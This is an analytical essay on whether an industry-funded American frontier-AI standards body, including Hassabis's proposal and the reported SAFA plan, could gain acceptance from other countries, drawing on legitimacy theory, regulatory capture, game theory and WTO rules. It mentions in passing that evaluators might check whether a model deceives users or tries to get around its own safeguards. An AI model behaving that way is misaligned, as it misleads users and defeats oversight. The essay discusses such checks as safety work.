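# Can an industry-funded national body set international AI standards?

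## The proposed American AI standards body

Artificial intelligence (AI) standards specify how developers should build, test or operate AI systems. Governments, companies and international organisations all write them, and nobody has authority over the whole field. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would write standards for the most capable models and test models against them. The AI industry would pay most of its costs, and Hassabis hoped its work would be the starting point for standards that all countries share.

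Whether other countries could reasonably accept such standards as their own is a separate question from whether the United States should have them. A standards body's host state is the country where it is incorporated and whose law binds it. An outside state is any other country that the body asks to rely on its work. An outside state accepts a standard when it officially relies on it, by citing it in law, adopting it as a national standard, or recognising the results of tests under it. No industry-funded national body has yet sought this acceptance for AI standards, so much of the evidence comes from older fields such as accounting, cryptography and aviation.

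### Standards, tests and laws

A standard sets out requirements, tests or practices for repeated use. Following it is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory. For bicycle helmets, engineers might agree on a standard under which a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops it onto a steel anvil from a given height and measures the shock to the head, which must stay under a limit. A laboratory then tests helmets this way and certifies those that pass. This is called conformity assessment, which covers testing, auditing and certifying. A legislature may then forbid shops to sell helmets without a certificate. Different organisations can write the standard, assess conformity and make the standard compulsory, so a government can enforce a standard it had no part in writing. One job can also fail when another is done well, as when a careless laboratory misapplies a good standard.

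For AI, conformity assessment is the least developed of the three. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI called third-party checking a "critical missing trust layer". It welcomed the work of the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria assessors can apply to a particular model or application.

Several kinds of organisation set standards, and they differ in who votes on them. States create a treaty body, such as the International Telecommunication Union, by agreement and govern it themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national bodies. Each country is represented by one standards organisation, which may be private, like the American National Standards Institute. The members of a consortium, such as the group behind Bluetooth, are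 companies. A regulator is a public authority with statutory power to make binding rules. A self-regulatory organisation falls between a consortium and a regulator. It is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public regulator.

In *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Axios compared Hassabis's plan for a self-regulatory organisation with the plans of the heads of two rival laboratories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that licenses aircraft, with power from its first day to block a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Axios also reported that critics mainly feared capture, in which the companies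 bound by the rules would end up controlling whoever writes them.

### What Hassabis proposed

The body would be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, with federal oversight. It would need substantial funding to compete for first-rate engineers and buy computing power for large-scale tests, and Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry. Independent technical experts would sit on the board with representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, reported from an interview with him that independent members would hold the majority, industry and government would have seats, and the body would answer to the US government.

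The body's first job would be to decide which models it covers. It would choose a set of benchmarks, which are common tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold on them. A model above the threshold would count as a frontier model and its developer as a frontier lab. Everything below, including most work by start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The choice of benchmarks would therefore help determine which developers the rules apply to. Hassabis wanted the body to revise its evaluations often, perhaps every quarter at first, and to retire benchmarks that no longer showed differences between models.

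At first, frontier labs would voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. The body would assess them for dangerous capabilities, including those related to cyberattacks and biological threats, and might look for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to get around its own safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. The frontier labs would help design the early tests. Over time, the body would write held-out tests that the labs never see, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer those and little else.

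Review would be voluntary at first. Once the assessments had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could apply to models from any country, open or closed. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough.

He wrote two sentences on how the framework would reach other countries. He argued that the American effort would be "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and that ideally it would spur other countries to agree on how to manage the worst risks. His plan gives foreign governments no seat on the board, no vote on the benchmarks and no way to contest a result. Axios reported that he had briefed European officials before he published, but the plan does not require the body to consult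 them.

An alternative was to begin with governments. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued for using the public testing centres that several countries had set up, because they combine technical skill with a mandate to work abroad. It considered three groups: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the European Union; the United States and other signatories together with China; and all countries. Each option would involve other governments from the start, which Hassabis seems to have given up for speed. When he spoke to Axios, weeks after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models temporarily, he wanted the new body working within months, ideally before the end of the year.

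### The financial model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis named as the model for his proposal, is a private non-profit corporation that supervises American brokerage firms. It was formed in 2007, but its legal design dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers to police themselves through a registered association, provided that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervised it. A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, in nearly every case, join FINRA. Members cannot escape its rules by resigning, because they would lose the right to do that business.

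FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them, takes comments, and approves or rejects them. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and its panels can fine a firm or bar a person from the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
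| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade for the US public | Voluntary review at first; later a model must pass to enter the US market |
| Money | Members pay fees that rise with revenue, staff and trading | Mostly from industry; no formula for who pays what |
| Rules | The SEC approves or rejects them | The body writes its own tests and thresholds; no named agency approves them |
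| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent members in the majority, with industry, government and open-source seats |
| Object of scrutiny | The conduct of firms and their staff | The abilities and safeguards of a model before release |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | Exclusion from the US market once tests are compulsory; no appeal procedure |
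| Reach abroad | None over brokers who serve only foreign clients | Frontier models from any country that enter the US market |

The proposed body resembles FINRA most in its funding and least in how its rules would be approved. Brokers pay for FINRA, but a public agency they do not fund decides whether its rules stand. Hassabis asked for federal oversight without saying who would exercise it or whether the overseer could strike down a benchmark. For other countries, this omission matters more than the funding, because it leaves open whether anyone outside the industry would make the final decision.

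FINRA is also an odd precedent for an international standard-setter, because other countries have not adopted its rules. Britain, Japan and the European Union write their own rules for brokers, and a foreign firm deals with FINRA only when it seeks American customers. FINRA's record therefore bears only on whether an industry can pay for its own policing under a strong public supervisor.

### From federal oversight to a private plan

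Hassabis's essay drew praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Axios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then discussed a joint standards body, and those talks were under way before Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. OpenAI confirmed its part in the talks on 15 September, in a statement that appeared in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

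By then the government no longer had a role. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and had even drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Other accounts, broadly compatible with this one, point to pressure from outside the administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia had also opposed new rules.

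On 24 September, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* in The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The fullest retelling of that report, 李's Chinese-language *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would step in further.

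As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how the labs should carry out their existing public promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted to add to the tests at the US Commerce Department's small testing centre, but the group had not agreed on how to divide the work.

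Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to come under the first round of evaluations, though SAFA would write the benchmarks that could bring them in later. Some people in the industry feared that this would create a barrier for competitors who had not helped write the standards. Candidates under discussion for the top posts included Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar and Condoleezza Rice, who had all served in US administrations, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautions that some people on the list had not been formally contacted.

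OpenAI's statement confirms the talks. The name, functions and candidates were reported by only one publication, citing unnamed people, and Stan noted that nobody had said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. The unnamed people described a consortium that aims to do a regulator's work. It would be funded by industry, as in Hassabis's plan, but without the federal supervisor he proposed.

Losing the supervisor could also expose the body to antitrust claims. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output or shut out rivals, and a group of leading AI companies that wrote entry tests for others, or arranged a common slowdown, could be accused of both. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, answered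 that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging". Securities self-regulators such as FINRA have a defence against antitrust claims. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them. A body with no federal supervisor could hardly use the same defence.

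Ferguson's worry also applies to any foreign country with its own AI companies. A test that suits the products of three American firms could hold back a foreign competitor as well as a domestic one, and the foreign competitor's government would have no antitrust chairman taking part in the discussions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Zuckerberg and Huang, who had resisted a common regulator, both signed.

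*Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, in The Tribune, quotes the accord at length, starting with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company undertakes to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that legislators might later turn these steps into law. These terms are close to Meta's position, which ETV Bharat summarised as leaving each company to answer for its own products, and quite different from having one examiner for all companies.

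Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that it is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and creates no government certificate. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord involves less mutual policing than that suggests, since each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but found several questions unanswered. Congress was unlikely to answer them soon, as Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described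 it as at an impasse and the accord as a stopgap.

The deadlines date from 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, of which Ferguson is a vice-chair. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last promise is weaker, since the White House wording carried by CNA says only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

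The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing safety controls, according to TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*. The Forum is an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Accrediting auditors was to be one of SAFA's main functions, so the choice of the Forum suggests that SAFA was not yet ready to do it. No announcement by the three companies supports a news aggregator's October report that SAFA had launched. As of early December 2026, SAFA is most safely described as a plan with a working group, a provisional name and no public rules.

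By then Hassabis had given up running Google's AI work to become chair of DeepMind, and on 4 December he was in London backing a set of AI principles under the patronage of King Charles III, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He was still calling for international standards.

SAFA also has no obvious public supervisor. The Commerce Department's testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that in November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had been told to report informally to a White House office. The SEC can overrule FINRA because it has statutory authority and a large expert staff. To oversee SAFA in the same way, the American government would first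 have to build an agency with similar authority and expertise.

### What an outside state might accept

If SAFA, or something closer to Hassabis's original proposal, opens, an outside state could face three requests that require very different amounts of trust.

A foreign government might be asked to accept the written standard, meaning its test protocols, thresholds and rules for reporting incidents. Its experts could review each document separately and reject or change parts before endorsing it for use at home. Who paid for the drafting matters less when the government can check the text itself. Two features of Hassabis's plan make that harder than it would be for a helmet standard. Because the standard would be revised quarterly, a government that endorsed one version would soon be relying on an old text unless it promised in advance to follow later versions. Held-out tests also work only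 while they stay secret, so governments could not check that part of the standard unless the body let their experts see the tests in confidence.

Another country might be asked to accept a test result, treating a model that passed in the United States as having passed at home. Countries often accept each other's results through mutual recognition agreements, which spare manufacturers from repeating the same tests in every market. A test result is harder to check than the text of a standard, because the other country would be relying on the examiners' skill and on their willingness to fail the products of companies that pay them. Some of the evidence might also be secret if the National Laboratories had tested the model for dangers to American security.

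The most that other governments could be asked to accept is the body's authority to decide which models count as frontier models, whether a developer may release one, and when the labs should slow down. A country that agreed would be bound by decisions not yet made, from a body in which it had no vote and whose governing law the United States could change. Hassabis did not ask other governments for that much, but his plan would have some of the same effect without their consent. A developer in Paris or Seoul that wanted American customers would have to pass the body's tests, whatever its own government thought of them.

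## Theories of why states accept or refuse a foreign standard

A country may follow an American test because it trusts the testers, or because its companies depend on American customers. Political theorists study the first reason as legitimacy, and political economists study the second as bargaining power.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Other countries could therefore trust a standards body that does not deserve it, or fail to trust one that does. Whether they could reasonably accept a body's standards is a normative question, so their behaviour alone cannot answer it.

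### When a rule-maker deserves acceptance

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argued that modern government draws its legitimacy from two sources. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what the governed want, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems while keeping rulers and special interests from abusing power. Scharpf argued that neither fully makes up for a lack of the other. A body funded by American developers would have almost no input legitimacy abroad, because foreigners would not vote for its board or anyone who oversaw it. Its legitimacy there would depend on whether its tests caught dangerous models.

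Scharpf also held that a rule needs more justification the more it may damage people's interests. European product standards drew little public objection for decades because few people thought they threatened anything important. A common form for reporting AI incidents would probably draw as little. A decision to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need a much stronger justification, as would a test that shut a country's largest AI company out of the American market.

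Democracies give such decisions to independent agencies and central banks, but an elected legislature can usually reverse an agency's choices or end its independence. Japan's parliament could do neither to an American corporation. It could only withdraw Japan's acceptance, so an agreement that made withdrawal slow or expensive would remove Japan's only democratic check on the corporation.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) added "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, which covers efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. This is where an industry-funded body could improve most without changing who pays for it. It could publish drafts, take comments from abroad, explain why it rejected any of them, and record how each board member voted on a benchmark. These steps would not give foreigners a vote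 or make a weak test work, but bad procedure could discredit even a body that let foreigners vote and used effective tests.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about institutions such as the World Trade Organization, whose members are states. They presume that such an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. They add three criteria: it must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets, and weaker if a feasible alternative would do much better.

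Since outsiders can rarely check these things, Buchanan and Keohane also require an institution to give information to independent critics whose interests differ from its own. The critics must be able to challenge its conduct and the terms of its accountability, including whom it answers to. An institution that persistently withholds the information gives outsiders reason to distrust it. Buchanan and Keohane compare such an institution to a used-car seller who will not let the buyer's mechanic look at the car.

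SAFA would begin without any state's consent, though governments could give it later by endorsing its standards. It would meet the requirement of comparative benefit only if public testing centres, separately or together, could not do the job about as well. Openness would be the hardest requirement to meet because the held-out tests must stay secret. Showing them in confidence to foreign governments' experts would let each government rely on its own experts to check them.

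Buchanan and Keohane think the common complaint that global institutions lack accountability misses the problem, which is whom they answer to. They point to the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. SAFA could likewise justify every dollar to the three companies and owe South Korea no explanation.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, objected that a philosopher's list of criteria does not show what people demand of real institutions. Those demands vary by field and period. He compared the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty between states, with private schemes that certify forests, fisheries and coffee. The private schemes faced far stricter demands for participation and open debate, although they governed much less. States could approve Kyoto through familiar diplomatic channels, while the schemes had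 to win over companies, campaigners and the people their rules affected.

Bernstein adds that private bodies in economic fields face lighter demands than those in social and environmental ones. AI standards could fall into either group, since the people who write them might hope for the deference that accountants receive, while the public might see rules about mass harm and expect a say. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, argues that democratic justification becomes more important to a body like ISO as it moves from technical subjects into social ones.

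Private schemes can also gain legitimacy gradually. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, proposed that market-driven certification goes through three phases. Companies judge a scheme partly by self-interest, but as the scheme matures they must increasingly see it as the proper authority. A developer in Seoul might first take SAFA's tests to reach American customers. On this theory, SAFA would gain lasting authority only if that developer, and its critics at home, came to see the rules as partly their own, which is hard to imagine while three American companies choose the board.

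These tests apply to bodies that claim authority, and Bernstein's definition of authority limits how far they matter here. People under an authority let its decisions replace their own judgement, so a body has no real authority over people who decide afresh each time whether to support it. A government that endorses standards one at a time keeps its own judgement and treats the American body as a supplier of drafts. The government needs good drafts and enough information to check them, but the body does not need a right to rule. The full tests apply when a government promises to follow future versions or to enforce the body's decisions about which models developers may release.

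### How an industry captures its rule-maker

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. A rule may be worth millions to each company it covers and cost each member of the public very little, so the companies organise to shape it and the public does not. Funding gives the companies influence, since a body that offends its funders may lose its budget. They also have information the rule-maker needs and employ most of the people it might hire. Capture therefore does not require bribery or even bad faith. Experiments on examiners paid by those they examine give a better idea of how strong money's effect is.

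*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* proposes judging AI standard-setters by their independence from vested interests, the soundness and breadth of their reasoning, and how they balance experts and democratic control. A body can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, skilled and honest engineers on a company-funded body might reason well about every question put to them, while the companies chose the questions.

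Capture could make the tests too weak, which would let American companies sell risky models to a foreign country's citizens, or too strict, which could keep that country's own developers out. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the second concern in September 2026, when he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he accepted the need for rules but disputed who should write them and whose interests they would protect.

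The U.S. government could also capture SAFA. A federal supervisor with the power to restrain the companies could also tell SAFA to be lenient with an American model or harsh with a foreign one. Without a supervisor, SAFA would be more vulnerable to pressure from the industry and somewhat less vulnerable to pressure from the government, and other states would have to judge which they feared more.

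### When states go along regardless

Theories of power start from the fact that countries often want a common standard but disagree about which one. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) describes this with a game called the Battle of the Sexes. In the version below, each country may use the American standard or the outside state's. Each cell gives the United States' ranking of the outcome first and the outside state's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference, so 4 is better than 2 but not twice as good.

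| | Outside state uses the American standard | Outside state uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses the American standard | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| United States uses the outside state's standard | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Both countries prefer either common standard to separate ones. Once they share a standard, neither gains by abandoning it on its own. If both use the American standard, the outside state's payoff would drop from 3 to 2 if it returned to its own. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and each country prefers a different one. Moving first can decide which outcome they reach. If American companies have already built their products and tests around the American standard, the outside state can only choose between a payoff of 3 for adopting it and 2 for keeping its own, so it adopts the American standard without thinking it the better of the two.

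Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that national power determines which state gets its preferred outcome in such disputes. A powerful country can move first, pay others to follow, or penalize them if they don't.

The game assumes that both sides benefit from a common standard. But if switching costs enough, the outside state's payoff of 3 drops below its alternative of 2, and it keeps its own standard whatever the other side does. This is why countries with the same mains voltage still have different electrical sockets. AI testing is younger, and switching should be cheaper now than after each country has written its own tests into law. This gives whoever moves first an advantage.

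AI also differs from sockets in that products can work well under different standards. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, noted that AI models from different companies have relatively little need to connect with one another. A model tested under British rules will run on a computer in Texas, whereas a train cannot run on the wrong gauge of track. Most AI standards aim instead to limit harm to other people or to make different countries' rules compatible. A state that refuses an American AI standard mainly faces repeated tests and restricted markets, so it has less incentive to adopt the standard than it would a railway gauge.

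Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, tested the power theory with a survey of manufacturers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The survey ran in 2001 and 2002 and received 1,385 responses from companies in five industries, including chemicals and medical devices. They also tested a rival theory, that engineers from different countries settle on whatever solution is technically best. Both theories implied that European and American companies should be about equally content with international standards. Under the power theory, this was because Europe and the United States were about equally powerful, and under the engineering theory, it was because nobody loses when experts find the best answer.

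Large majorities of both the European and American companies expected standards to become more international, but 93% of the European companies thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52% of the American ones. American companies also reported more often that the first drafts of international standards differed from what they already did.

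Büthe and Mattli attributed the gap between Europe and the United States to how each organises standard-setting at home. ISO and its electrical counterpart settle the scope of a standard early, rarely reopen it, and expect each country to present a single position. European countries usually have a single national standards organisation, which passes news to companies and works out a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, which sell standards for income and share what they know only with members. When companies on either side of the Atlantic succeeded in changing a draft, they named early involvement as by far the most important reason.

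The advantage is reversed in finance, where American institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their later book. They concluded that influence in private international bodies does not depend on a state's economic power.

The survey relied on companies' own accounts, predates modern AI, and was about organisations in which every member country has a vote. It is better evidence of who shapes a standard than of whether a state would accept one it had no part in. It implies that foreign developers who joined SAFA after the first benchmarks were written would have missed the stage that matters most. It also implies that SAFA might strengthen American laboratories inside ISO by giving them a common position, even if no country adopted SAFA's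 standards directly.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner puts much more weight on market size. Companies will change their products to keep access to a large market, so the governments of large markets write rules that others follow. In Cato Unbound (2007), he argued that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules on any subject. He then counted only the United States and the European Union as great powers, but China's market is now large enough for it to count as a great power in this sense.

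When the great powers agree and smaller countries object, a club of rich countries may set the rule and press the others to comply, as the G7 did with its standards against money laundering. When the great powers disagree, each may recruit other countries to its own standard, or they may all sign what Drezner calls a "sham standard." In *Globalization and Global Governance* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Kal Raustiala explained that sham standards look like rules but are too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. A declaration that every government will ensure "appropriate" testing of AI, without naming a test, would be an example.

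Ann Florini replied in Cato Unbound that Drezner had a useful point but badly overstated it by attributing so little influence to companies, campaigners and smaller states. SAFA partly supports her argument, since three companies went ahead with it after their own government had dropped the idea. But its influence abroad would still depend heavily on access to American customers, as Drezner would expect.

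His account also fits SAFA better than Büthe and Mattli's does. Good organisation can matter more than market size inside ISO because every member has a vote. Other countries would have no votes in SAFA, an American corporation, so their bargaining power would come from the size of their markets and their ability to test models themselves. The European Union could credibly threaten to make American developers pass European tests, but few smaller countries could do so alone.

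### An outside state's choice, in numbers

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, can add the risk of capture to the bargain. Suppose that a sound common standard is worth 10 to an outside state, that its own national rule is worth 4, and that the companies or the host state capture the common standard with probability *p*. If capture happens, the outside state loses 15, which leaves it with 10 − 15 = −5.

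The common standard is then worth 10 − 15*p* on average. The state should accept it if this is more than 4, that is, if *p* is below 0.4.

Now suppose the state may refuse individual texts, and this halves the loss from capture to 7.5. It should accept if 10 − 7.5*p* is more than 4, so the limit on *p* rises to 0.8. The state could then sensibly rely on a body it thought more likely than not to be captured.

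A threat can raise the limit just as much. Suppose there is no right to refuse texts, but the United States shuts out the companies of any country that keeps its own rule, so that keeping the rule is worth −2 instead of 4. The state should now accept if 10 − 15*p* is more than −2, and the limit is again 0.8. This time the limit rises because the alternative is worse, not because the arrangement is safer, as it was with the right of refusal. A list of the countries that accepted the standard would not show the difference. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about the World Trade Organization, arguing that weak democracies' consent is hardly voluntary when staying out would harm them so much.

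Countries would also differ in what they gave up by accepting the standard. A country with no testing centre, whose own rule was worth 1, could accept if the chance of capture was no higher than 0.6. A country with an excellent centre and a rule worth 8 should refuse if the chance was above about 0.13. The governments best able to check the body's work would therefore be the hardest to persuade, and acceptance by the others would be weaker evidence of the standard's quality.

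A foreign government would have to guess *p* from the body's funding, board and record, though the example treats it as known. The example also holds *p* fixed, but acceptance could raise it, because companies gain more from capturing a standard that forty countries use than one that binds a single country. A right of refusal could lower *p* by reducing that gain, since foreign governments could reject a captured text.

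Refusing a standard also costs the state money. If hiring enough experts to read every text cost it 2, the limit would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53. Secret tests and quarterly revisions would also make the right to refuse less useful. The right is worth little if the state can't tell a captured text from a sound one.

Averages are also a poorer guide when a loss cannot be reversed. A government can recover from a few years of unfair trade rules, but it might refuse to accept even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Yet refusing a weak American standard would not protect it from the consequences, because a model released in California could help someone attack a hospital in Portugal whatever Portugal's own rules were. An outside state must therefore count that risk whether it accepts or refuses the standard, and it has a reason to seek influence over the American tests even if it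 never adopts them.

The state may also have a third choice, such as a standard written jointly with other governments. If that standard were worth 7 to the state, the American body's standard would have to be worth more than 7 instead of more than 4, and the limit on *p* would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

If only power kept countries in an arrangement, they should leave once the threat weakened or their own testing improved. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons can outlast such changes. Countries staying when they had little to lose by leaving would therefore be stronger evidence of a body's legitimacy than countries joining when they had much to lose by refusing.

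### The case for an industry body

The best argument for letting the industry fund standard-setting and take part in it is that governments may be unable to do the work alone. Büthe and Mattli found that governments hand rule-making to private international organisations partly because their own regulators often lack the expertise and resources. The gap is probably wider in frontier AI, where the people who best understand a new model are often the ones who built it. A body with $200 million a year from the companies might find dangers that a public centre with $10 million would miss, and the industry's funding would then make people in every country safer.

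An industry body could also be faster. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. The experts said the established international organisations had strong reputations, sound procedures and broad representation, but struggled with the speed and complexity of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi recommended that these organisations handle settled questions and partner with newer, more agile institutions that would write detailed specifications for unsettled ones. An industry-funded body could be one of those partners, as long as someone else decided which of its specifications became international standards.

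However, expertise does not settle how much risk other people must bear. Suppose SAFA's engineers found, beyond dispute, that a new model raised an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%. Whether the model is safe enough to release would depend on what its benefits are worth, who receives them and who might die. The developer would collect the revenue, while a country with no AI industry might get cheaper software and an equal share of the danger. That country's government could trust every measurement of the model and still reasonably refuse to let an American board decide whether to release it.

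Moving the decision to ISO would not remove the difficulty, since the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that the established organisations also struggle with questions of value. The European Union faces the same problem with its own private standard-setters. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) found that the EU has strong incentives to delegate the technical detail of AI rules to these bodies, but an equally strong need to control them because that detail is politically charged. They also found that the EU has effective ways to intervene, but that using them might damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation.

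The industry body could design the tests and report the results, and each government could decide what result is good enough. Britain might then allow the model that raised the risk to 3% while South Korea refused it. Developers would still avoid repeated testing, which is much of a common standard's value to them, but they would not get a single decision that applies everywhere.

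## What counts as an international standard in trade law and EU law

A government that reviews each American standard and sets its own pass mark may have less freedom than it expects. If trade law treats the American text as an international standard, the government must base its own rules on that text or be ready to justify not doing so. International status also protects governments that follow the text, which makes that status valuable to anyone who writes standards.

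Both effects come from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It aims to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. Under the agreement, a standard is a voluntary document and a technical regulation is a compulsory one. Article 2.4 requires a member that regulates a product to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for its regulation. The member may depart from them only if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of the country's climate or a technological problem.

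Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a regulation does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves an aim such as safety or national security and is in accordance with a relevant international standard. Another country can try to rebut the presumption. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade-law blog, described the effects of an international standard as both offensive and defensive.

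Suppose South Korea required every AI-controlled surgical robot to pass a Korean test for deception. If SAFA's deception test were an international standard, the United States could complain at the WTO that Korea had ignored it. If Korea copied SAFA's test instead, any country whose robots failed would find the requirement harder to challenge.

Rules of this kind cover most trade. According to ANSI's *ITA Releases Infographic* (2026), the US Commerce Department estimated that technical barriers potentially affected 94.1% of American exports by value between 2016 and 2025. That figure measures how widely the rules apply and is weak evidence of how many sales exporters lost.

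### The duty to use a standard

The leading case on Article 2.4 is about canned sardines. From 1990, European law let companies use the name "preserved sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru canned a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body for food standards, had a standard that covered 21 species. The standard reserved the name "sardines" alone for the European fish and let companies sell the others as "X sardines", where X could be a country, region or species. Peru's exporters could therefore have sold their fish as "Peruvian sardines" under the Codex standard, but European law forbade it.

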